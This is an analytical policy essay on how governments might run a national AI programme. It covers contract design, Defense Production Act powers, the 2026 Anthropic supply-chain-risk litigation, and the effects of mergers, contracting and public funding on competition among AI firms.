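Among these programmes, success was associated with a clear test, ready science and a guaranteed buyer, but not with competition. Apollo succeeded with little competition, while energy research had plenty and was less successful.

Eight past programmes cannot show which condition mattered. The first three conditions nearly always appear together, so their effects cannot be separated. A condition could also match the successes by coincidence. Suppose somebody checked 20 irrelevant features, each present by chance in four of the eight programmes. There are 70 ways to choose four programmes from eight, so each feature has a one in 70 chance of matching the four successes exactly. The chance that at least one of the 20 would match is about 25%.

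Hindsight makes the link between clear goals, ready technology and success look even stronger. People can rarely say that a programme with a vague goal has reached it, so programmes with clear goals are more likely to be counted as successes. Whether a technology is ready is even harder to judge in advance. DARPA thought its technologies were ready in 1983, while DuPont's engineers thought the odds of success were poor in 1942.

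Other programmes show that these conditions are not enough. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. The goal was easy to test, the military was the buyer and two companies developed rival engines, but the aircraft never flew. The reactor's shielding was too heavy, and long-range missiles removed much of the need for the aircraft. The Superconducting Super Collider had a clear purpose and relied largely on known engineering, but Congress cancelled it over its cost.

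A better study would choose programmes before anyone knew how they would end. *Large Nondefense R&D Projects in the Budget*, a Congressional Budget Office paper by Moore and Webre (1991), provides a very small sample of this kind. The three largest projects in it were the collider, a space station and a set of Earth-observing satellites. The government later cancelled the collider and scaled back the other two. Moore and Webre accept that only the government can bear the risk of such projects, but they found too little evidence to say how it should divide its money between large and small projects.

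AI is in a better position than it was in 1983. Developers have methods that reliably produce more capable models, and customers already pay for those models. But nobody knows whether the methods lead to AGI, which has no agreed test. A programme to build data centres and power stations would resemble Apollo, because engineers already understand the parts. A programme to reach AGI, however, might depend on an invention that no one can schedule, as Strategic Computing did.

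## How can a government make private firms pursue a national goal?

A government can ask a company for help, pay it, order it to put government work first, or take it over. The US government has done all four, but no court has decided whether it can order a company to build or alter an AI model. The government came close to trying in February 2026, when the defense secretary gave Anthropic three days to drop two restrictions on how the armed forces could use its models.

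The main instruments, from lightest to heaviest, divide cost, ownership and control in different ways:

| Instrument | Who bears the cost risk | Who owns the result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Company | Company | Company |
| Fixed-price purchase | Company | Government owns the goods or licenses the software | Government sets the specification, company the method |
| Cost-plus contract | Government | Depends on the contract | Government, with close supervision |
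| Milestone payments | Shared, stage by stage | Usually the company | Company, between agreed stages |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated plant | Government | Government owns the plant and its output | Government sets the goal, company runs the plant |
| Defense Production Act order | Depends on the contract behind the order | Depends on that contract | Government decides whose order comes first |
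| State shareholding | All shareholders | Company | Managers, unless the state's shares carry votes or vetoes |
| Nationalisation | Government | Government | Government |

Voluntary agreements cost the government little but are easy to break. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and protect their models' weights. The White House had no penalty for a company that broke its promise. Such agreements work best when companies already want to do roughly what the government asks, as with the compute and tokens companies offer the Genesis Mission.

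### Who pays when a job overruns?

Suppose a government wants a secure computing centre, and both it and the builder expect the work to cost $1 billion. They could agree on a fixed price of $1.07 billion. Alternatively, the government could repay whatever the work costs and add a fixed fee of $70 million. If the estimate is right, the two contracts cost the same. If the job overruns to $1.5 billion, they differ a great deal:

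| Contract | Final cost | Government pays | Company's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $1 billion | $1.07 billion | $70 million profit |
| Fixed price | $1.5 billion | $1.07 billion | $430 million loss |
| Cost plus fixed fee | $1 billion | $1.07 billion | $70 million profit |
| Cost plus fixed fee | $1.5 billion | $1.57 billion | $70 million profit |
| Cost plus fee, overrun shared equally | $1.5 billion | $1.32 billion | $180 million loss |

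Under the fixed price, the company pays for the whole overrun and keeps anything it saves, so it has a strong reason to control costs. Under the cost-plus contract, taxpayers pay the extra $500 million and the company still earns $70 million, so it has little reason to economise but doesn't profit from waste. If its fee were 7% of the final cost, the overrun would raise the fee to $105 million. US law bans fees of that kind because they reward overspending. It also caps fixed fees at 15% of the estimated cost for research and development and 10% for most other work.

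Governments still use cost-plus contracts for a lot of uncertain work, because a company that has to bear a risk will charge for it. Suppose the builder thinks there is a 40% chance that the job will cost $1.5 billion and a 60% chance that it will cost $1 billion. The average cost is then $1.2 billion, so the builder needs a fixed price of $1.27 billion to expect the same $70 million profit. A cost-plus contract would also cost the government $1.27 billion on average. But the builder would probably want a higher fixed price, since it would lose $230 million if the job cost $1.5 billion. A government with thousands of contracts can absorb such a loss more easily.

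A fixed price also protects taxpayers only while the company can and will pay for overruns. In 1988 the US Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a fixed-price contract to develop the A-12, a stealthy attack aircraft. The companies went over budget and asked for relief, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled the programme in 1991. No A-12 ever flew, and the two sides fought over the money in court until 2014.

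A fixed-price contract suits a data centre fairly well because builders know roughly what one costs. Nobody could name a sensible price for AGI, so a cost-plus contract would be more realistic. The company would then have to open its accounts to government auditors, which frontier AI firms have rarely had to do.

So far, the US government has mostly avoided this choice by buying access to models that investors have already paid to develop, so taxpayers do not pay if a training run goes over budget. But the company keeps control of the model. Anthropic and the government later fought over that control.

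### What public money buys

NASA has used milestone payments to limit its losses without managing every detail. In 2006 it agreed to help two companies develop spacecraft to carry cargo to the International Space Station, and paid them fixed sums as they reached agreed stages. SpaceX succeeded and received about $396 million. Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise enough private money, and NASA ended its agreement with the company after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million. The companies owned what they built and could sell it to others.

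Milestones for AI would be harder to write. A government could pay when a data centre reaches a certain capacity, but there is no agreed test for AGI.

Government-owned, contractor-operated facilities are still common in the United States, where contractors run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. In an AI version, a company would train models in a state data centre, and the state could keep the finished weights on its own machines. However, the company's staff would learn how to train such models, and the company could use that knowledge in its next commercial product. DuPont, by contrast, had little use for plutonium when it left Hanford.

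In the Manhattan Project, the government usually got the patents on research it paid for. Since the 1980s, federal contractors have usually been able to keep ownership of their inventions, while the government gets a free licence to use them. For software written for the armed forces, the government's rights depend on how much of the development it paid for. For software already on the market, the government usually accepts the seller's ordinary licence.

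Frontier models mostly fall under that last rule, so the seller's usage policy applies to the armed forces unless they negotiate a different one. The law firm Wiley describes such policies as common among AI vendors in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The government has also had to encourage these companies to bid for defence contracts. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) describes several administrations' efforts to attract developers of AI and other new technologies.

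### What the Defense Production Act allows

Three parts of the Defense Production Act remain in force, subject to periodic renewal by Congress.

Title I of the US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets him allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. The Defense Department places about 300,000 of these priority orders a year, nearly all of them routine, and reserves the top "DX" rating for a few programmes. The act protects a company from being sued if it delays another customer's order to comply. Anyone who wilfully refuses an order faces up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

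Title III lets the government offer companies grants, loans, guarantees and promises to buy to help them expand production, though companies can decline the money. The government can also install its own equipment in private factories.

Title VII contains several other powers, including one to demand information from industry. President Joe Biden used that power in an October 2023 executive order to make developers of the largest AI models report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Title VII also allows competitors to cooperate under government supervision with some protection from antitrust law.

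### Could it force a company to train a model?

A government order would probably be easiest to defend if it required priority access to a model that a company already sells, on the company's usual terms. Title I covers services as well as goods, and such an order would resemble an ordinary priority order.

The government's power to order the same model without its usage restrictions is much more doubtful. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply what was ordered. A company would argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that the rule covers terms like price and payment, and that the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept the order anyway.

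An order to retrain a model would go further, because the company would have to make a product it had never sold. The company could also argue that its decisions about what a model will and won't write are protected speech. An order to hand over the weights would amount to taking property. The government might argue that weights are a material it can allocate, but this seems weak because the original Act gave the president a separate power to requisition property, in Title II, and Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

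Even if the government won in court on retraining, it might not get much, because a judge who can order a company to deliver a file still can't easily make unwilling researchers do their best work.

### Shares, vetoes and seizure

The size of a state shareholding is a poor guide to how much control it brings. In August 2025 the US government acquired just under 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Two months earlier it had obtained a single "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. That share gives the president a veto over moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. In China, a state-backed investor bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and received one of its three board seats.

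A golden share in a frontier AI firm could let a government block a foreign sale or the release of a dangerous model. Vetoes are much less useful for making a firm build something, because they can only stop it from doing other things.

Nationalisation would remove that limit, but in most circumstances a president would need authority from Congress. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so. Woodrow Wilson had authority from Congress when he took over the railways in the First World War. A law of 1948 still lets the president take over the plant of a company that refuses certain military orders, though nobody has tested it on an AI developer. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for what it takes.

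If a government nationalised one company, the staff could still resign, and competitors would remain outside the project. Barnett and Scher's questions for further research include how a US national project would bring in other developers, at home and abroad.

### What the government demanded from Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out most of the undisputed facts about the Anthropic case. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company had passed an 18-month security review, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It prohibited mass surveillance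 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to provide Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the department would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and government contractors. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to comply.

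Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two laws. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a revised contract and wrote "I think we are very close here".

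Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. They are not quite contradictory, since a sole supplier that might refuse to supply would be both essential and a danger. But Hegseth had also told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, which makes it harder to argue that Claude was essential.

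### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws have different routes of appeal. The courts reached opposite results:

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
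| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Government's motive, as the judges saw it | To punish public criticism | To respond to a refused contract term |

Lin also ruled against Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and against most of the agencies that had stopped using Claude on Trump's orders. She noted that the department could still choose another supplier.

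In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court's majority that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Department of War unsure whether it would work when needed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the case file identify this as the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The majority did not think Anthropic had bad intentions, but held that the law depends on the company's conduct, not its motives.

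The evidence on these points is mixed. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation, and neither side in California disputed this. The best-known refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. But Michael said that Anthropic had expected officials to call in real time when they needed an exception to its rules, and a commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement.

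The judges also disagreed about whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude. Lin found that the company cannot see, change or switch off a model once the department is running it. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't keep using old ones. Both points are true, but the department tests every new version before using it, so Anthropic would have to hide a change from those tests. Tests can miss things, but that is a risk with any company's model.

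Each court relied on timing to judge the government's motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the government acted only when negotiations failed. Lin emphasised that officials first raised the supply chain threat after the dispute became public. Officials also cited the company's "hostile manner through the press" to justify the designation. The refusal and the publicity came so close together that the dates alone cannot show which one prompted the designation. The ban on unrelated business is better evidence of punishment, because it did nothing to protect the department's own systems.

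Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not an open disagreement over terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

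The government's case is that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to label the supplier a security risk, since many military suppliers could refuse to renew a contract.

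### Where the dispute stands

The Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military decisions during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order a "resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

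The September ruling lets the department continue removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

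The court had not decided that request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the judges could rehear the case and still side with the government.

Neither side has treated the break as total. After the California ruling, Anthropic said it was still focused on "working productively with the government" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In April, while the two sides were in court, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model.

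The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court had to decide how much power the Act gives it. If the September ruling survives, officials may not need that question answered, because they could instead threaten to exclude a company that rejects their terms, which is simpler than proving they can force it to work.

That threat depends on the government having another supplier. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. A national AI project that merged the leading developers would leave the government with no other American supplier, so it would have to persuade or compel the merged one.

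### What a company gains and loses

The government's influence over Anthropic's other customers was worth much more than its own purchases. Its agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, while the company told the California court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and the court blocked the restrictions before anyone could check it. But more than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with a federal agency.

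Electricity and building permits may attract AI companies more than contracts do. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for private AI data centres and power plants. A company short of chips would also benefit from a priority rating that put it ahead of its competitors. The government can also help guard model weights against foreign spies, or accept liability for accidents as it did for DuPont.

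In return, the company gives up some control over who uses its models and for what. It may also have to reveal how it trains them, since officials who complain about operating a "black box" will want to know how the models were made. Auditors and security staff would learn things the company now hides from its rivals, and some might later work for those rivals.

Foreign customers might leave as well. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, the German government ended a contract with the US telecoms company Verizon. A frontier AI firm partly owned by the US government, or under its orders, would probably find it harder to sell to foreign ministries and banks. Foreign companies with good alternatives would have the most reason to switch.

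Staff can leave a firm more quickly than customers can. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, although their employers compete with it. These employees are a minority, and others want to work on national defence. But a frontier AI firm can depend heavily on a few researchers, who can easily find other jobs.

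Whether a company accepts government money and the conditions attached depends largely on how easily it can raise money elsewhere. As long as investors will pay for data centres, a frontier AI firm can afford to turn down a government contract, though Anthropic's experience shows that refusing can be expensive. If private funding ran out, the same company might accept auditors, usage terms and a state shareholder to stay in business.

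## What would a state programme do to competition between AI firms?

Merging the leading American AI developers into one national project would end competition between them, at least while the project lasted. Giving contracts to a few companies would preserve some competition but make those companies hard to replace. Spreading public money widely could create new competitors, though probably few that could afford to train frontier models.

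Two of these arrangements already exist on a small scale. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, while the Genesis Mission's first 278 projects are closer to open funding. No government has merged its leading AI companies. The table gives judgements about the likely effects of each arrangement if it were much larger.

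| | One merged project | A few contractors | Open funding for many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry by new firms | Very hard | Possible, but contractors have a head start | Easier, though not at the frontier |
| Prices | The project or the state sets them | Competitive at first, less so once buyers depend on a supplier | The market sets them |
| Variety of research | Least | Some, but contractors may favour similar methods | Most, in small experiments |
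| Chips and staff | The project takes most of them | Contractors come first | More organisations get some |
| Customers outside the programme | Depend on what the project agrees to sell | Can still buy, perhaps after a delay | Have the most choice |

### What a merger would save

Competing AI developers duplicate a lot of work. They gather much the same data, and because they rarely publish their failures, each has to find out for itself which training methods don't work. A merged project could do this work once and use the freed-up chips for something else. This is a real saving when every developer can use the same answer, as in testing models for dangerous abilities. But separate teams protect against a shared mistake when nobody knows the answer, as the several vaccine makers in Operation Warp Speed did.

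The fullest comparison of one project with several is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, points out that competition gives companies a strong reason to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project would lack that reason and might keep its best models for itself. Rival companies also employ the people best able to notice when another developer is hiding something.

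A government could design a merged project to reduce these problems. For example, it could limit the project to training and testing basic models, and require it to share them with private companies that would adapt them and compete to sell them. But Forethought doubts that such rules would last. The merged project wouldn't need sales to survive, as a company with competitors does. It would sell only because a policy required it to, and it might become powerful enough to ignore the policy. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power, but it calls this very uncertain.

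High training costs could also reduce the number of developers without state involvement. Forethought suggests that if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers could split the revenue and both cover their costs. This is a little too generous, because competition also lowers prices. Suppose training costs each developer $100 billion, running costs are negligible, and a single seller would have revenue of $220 billion. Two sellers charging the same price as a single seller would each receive $110 billion and make a $10 billion profit. If competition cut their total revenue to $180 billion, each would receive $90 billion and lose $10 billion. A second developer that expected this would stay out.

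A government could keep both developers in business for $20 billion, and customers would save at least $40 billion. But those savings would come out of the sellers' profits, and the country would have spent another $100 billion on training a second model. Competition would have to justify that cost through better models or wider use. This is the best economic argument for a merger, and it grows stronger as training gets more expensive. Investors evidently don't think training is expensive enough yet to justify a merger, since they still pay for several companies to train their own models.

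### The atomic energy monopoly

The United States has already tried a state monopoly on a new technology. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* listed "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among its policy aims, but it made the new Atomic Energy Commission the only owner of all fissionable material, meaning the enriched uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb or reactor. The Commission also owned every plant that could make enough of it for a weapon.

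Companies could run those plants under contract and do research, but they needed a licence to make the equipment. The Act (Public Law No. 585) also revoked patents on inventions that were useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and provided for compensation to their owners.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created what *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) calls a virtual government monopoly. Some electricity companies wanted to explore nuclear power, but the Act's secrecy rules denied them the technical data. In 1953 their representatives told Congress that industry could make progress only if lawmakers relaxed those rules.

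Congress opened the government's nuclear monopoly to private firms in 1954, mostly for reasons of foreign policy. The country had no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had warned of a "nuclear power race". Rivalry with the Soviet Union had also been a reason to create the monopoly in 1946.

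In January 1955 the Commission invited companies to build demonstration reactors. It offered to do research in its own laboratories, contribute fixed sums to the companies' research and let them use government fuel free for seven years. The companies would pay for construction. Nobody yet knew which type of reactor was best, so the Commission wanted them to try several designs.

By August five electricity companies or groups of companies had announced plans, two of them without government help. Walker and Wellock report that this pleased and rather surprised the Commission. Most of the industry held back because reactors were expensive, quick profits were unlikely and an accident was possible. In 1956 two Democrats proposed a bill for the government to build six pilot plants itself, each with a different design, but it was narrowly defeated.

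The opening was also incomplete, because the government still owned the nuclear material in licensed plants until Congress changed the law in 1964, according to a note to the US Code on the legal reference site CustomsMobile. After the opening, the Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and Walker and Wellock write that this gradually damaged its credibility as a regulator. A government that ran a national AI project while regulating the project's remaining competitors would have a similar conflict of interest.

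It is hard to say how much the monopoly delayed nuclear power. Britain's programme was also a state monopoly, and it opened Calder Hall in October 1956, more than a year before the first full-scale American nuclear power station started up. The American case is better evidence that competition can be slow to appear after a government permits it. AI is different because a merged project would have to take apart a large private industry that already serves hundreds of millions of people, whereas in 1946 Congress prevented a nuclear industry from forming.

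### From 51 contractors to 5

In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told defence executives over dinner that the government could no longer afford to keep all their companies in business. The Cold War was over and military budgets were falling. Many mergers followed. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which deal directly with the government, fell from 51 to five: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing.

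| Weapons category | US suppliers, 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total for all ten categories in the report | 62 | 31 | 25 |

(The totals count a company once for each category it supplies.)

About five-sixths of the decline in the number of suppliers had happened by 1998. The sharp rise in military spending after the September 2001 attacks slowed the mergers but did not bring back the lost suppliers. New entrants face long waits between major programmes, and a company that loses one competition may not be able to keep its engineers until the next.

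About 90% of the Pentagon's contract awards still involve at least two bidders, but many of these awards are for things like food service and building maintenance. The competitive share of contract spending fell from 58.3% in 2014 to 50.1% in 2020. For major weapons and equipment, it is usually between 15% and 40%.

The mergers have had a less obvious effect on prices. The Department of Defense says that studies have found no strong correlation between consolidation and the prices of its programmes, though it worries about weaker innovation and fragile supply chains. The economists Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan found in a 2020 study that consolidation led to more contracts awarded without competition and more cost-plus contracts, but not to a significant rise in the cost of major weapons. They attribute this to the Pentagon often being the only customer, which lets it bargain hard.

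Later evidence on whether competition keeps costs down is hard to interpret. In 2018, Northrop bought one of the two American makers of large rocket motors. The following year, Boeing dropped out of the competition to build a new nuclear missile, complaining that the purchase gave Northrop an unfair advantage. Northrop won as the only bidder, and by July 2024 the expected cost of the missile programme had risen 81%, to about $141 billion. But officials attributed most of the increase to launch sites and command centres, so a second bidder might not have prevented it.

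If Carril and Duggan are right that hard bargaining by a single customer kept weapons prices down, a government might still get good terms from a few AI contractors. But hospitals, small businesses and foreign companies that buy the same models would have much less bargaining power, and would probably pay more if competition weakened.

### Scarce chips and locked-in buyers

A company can weaken competitors without buying them if it controls something they need. The Department of Defense warns that a contractor who buys a supplier may stop selling to rivals, charge them more or learn their secrets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are already in a similar position, because they rent computing power to AI developers and also build their own models. A large state contract could strengthen them as both suppliers and competitors.

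Priority orders would add to this problem. Suppose chipmakers produce 100 units a quarter, and companies outside the state programme buy 40 of them. If the government gives its contractors priority and their purchases rise from 60 units to 80, the outsiders' supply falls by half. They couldn't count on getting the chips back by paying more, because a supplier has to fill priority orders first. The Defense Production Act's rules in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* also bar the supplier from charging more for those orders than for comparable ones.

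The effect on staff is less predictable. A programme with strict security clearances would exclude many of the foreign researchers who now work for American AI companies. If the government used a few contractors, those researchers could stay on commercial projects or join a smaller competitor. If it merged the leading developers, the excluded researchers might find their best opportunities abroad.

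Buyers can become dependent as well. The Pentagon reports that some contractors have used their control of designs and data to stop it from switching suppliers, a problem known as vendor lock. It now aims to negotiate for the rights it needs early, while companies are still competing for the work.

An agency that builds its software around one AI model would also find it costly to switch, especially if a replacement needed as long a security review as Claude did. But AI models are easier to replace than fighter jets, and officials evidently thought agencies could phase out Claude within six months. Keeping several models approved at all times would make switching easier still, but would require more reviews.

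### Permission to cooperate

Competitors that share plans or divide up work usually risk breaking antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives them a legal defence if they do so under a voluntary agreement that the president has initiated and the government has approved.

To approve an agreement, the government must first find that conditions may directly threaten national defence or preparations for it. The official in charge must certify that the agreement is necessary, and the attorney general must find that no option less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Participants have to keep records and let officials attend their meetings. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it, and the attorney general can end it sooner.

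This gives companies only partial immunity. Under the U.S. Code, a company that is sued has to prove that it followed the agreement's terms and that the government actively supervised it. The defence fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. Unlike most of the Act, these protections are permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*.

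In April 2026, the government approved a revised agreement of this kind for American nuclear fuel companies. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026) describes a consortium that covers most of the supply chain, from milling uranium to reprocessing used fuel, and includes a subcommittee on economics and finance. The notice repeats the legal test but doesn't explain why a narrower agreement would not have been enough. If officials treated AI the same way, the test might not restrain them much.

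AI companies could use such an agreement to share information about foreign spies or to test each other's models. It might also protect a joint slowdown, which would otherwise look a lot like competitors agreeing to restrict output. Section 708 deals with agreements between separate companies, so it would not cover a permanent merger. The law also requires participants to be reasonably representative of their industry, so the three or four largest developers might have to admit smaller ones.

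### Does talk of a race protect large companies?

Technology companies have used competition with China as an argument against competition law at home. The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against these companies' power, documents this in *US-China AI Race* (2023). One of its examples is Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, captured by a photographer, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

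In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that four competition bills threatened national security. Twelve former senior officials made a similar argument in a letter. Politico later reported that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. None of the four bills became law.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the same companies now want subsidies and other support as well as freedom from regulation, and that governments are coming to see them as "too strategically important" to fail. Glickman, Kak and Myers West, two of whom run the institute, write that in an arms race, restraining a company looks as unpatriotic as blocking the Manhattan Project would have. They add that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country competitive.

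The institute's examples show that companies made this argument, but not that it determined any outcome. President Biden rejected it in a 2021 order, stating that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, not tolerance of domestic ones. In 2024, the Justice Department persuaded a court that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. China also took action against its own national champions, Alibaba and Tencent.

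The idea of a race also had sources other than companies protecting their profits. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Biden officials adopted it partly because they thought AGI might come soon and give its first owner lasting dominance. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, also called the industry's consolidation a threat to American competitiveness.

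State money could strengthen the institute's argument, though, by giving the government its own reasons to protect particular companies. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that Trump had discussed a public shareholding with OpenAI for more than a year and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the state to take half of each leading AI company.

A government that owned shares in OpenAI but not in its competitors would gain whenever it gave OpenAI a contract that could have gone to one of them. Sanders's plan would treat the leading companies equally, but the state would then profit if they all raised their prices. The officials who enforce competition law would need a good deal of independence from the officials who manage the shares.

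### Could public money add competitors?

The AI market was already concentrated before any government proposed a large programme, so doing nothing would not guarantee an open market. *AI, Innovation and the Public Good* observes that a few companies control much of the computing power, training data and cloud services, and considers how industrial policy could reduce other organisations' dependence on these companies.

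Competition between AI models is healthier than competition in computing power. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) found that the best models were converging in performance and that more developers were producing good ones. This can happen even when a few companies control most of the computing power, because many developers rent from them. A government that wanted more competition would therefore do better to start with computing power than with another chatbot.

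A state programme could widen access to compute through public computing centres, but the effect on competition would depend partly on who owns the hardware. The US government has planned a National AI Research Resource to give researchers access to data and compute. The AI Now Institute objects that the resource would rely on partnerships with companies and so rent its compute from the dominant cloud providers. This would give more researchers access, but it would also give those providers another large customer. State-owned centres would not need to rent from them, although they would still have to buy chips in the same tight market.

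Rockets are a more encouraging example. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their launch businesses, and for years the joint company launched nearly all large American military satellites. NASA helped pay for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which the Air Force approved for military launches in 2015. The next year an Air Force general said that SpaceX's price to launch a navigation satellite was 40% below what the joint company had been charging. SpaceX also needed a lot of private money, and NASA had backed another company that failed. But the state got a second supplier for far less than it would have spent if it had built the rocket itself.

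Governments can also require the organisations they fund to share their results, as the public genome laboratories did, so that others can build on them. An AI programme could publish datasets and safety tests, but it would have good reasons to withhold the weights of its most dangerous models.

Forethought suggests a compromise to stop one developer from getting too far ahead. The leader would have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Competitors could then build on fairly recent work without getting the newest model. The rule would also reduce the leader's reward for investing, and every sale would create another copy that spies could steal.

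These measures could help more firms compete below the frontier without changing which firms lead at the frontier. The average Genesis award can pay for a useful experiment but not for a frontier model. To create a new frontier developer, a government would have to concentrate its money on a few companies and then avoid protecting them from later entrants.

### Subsidies and countries without a champion

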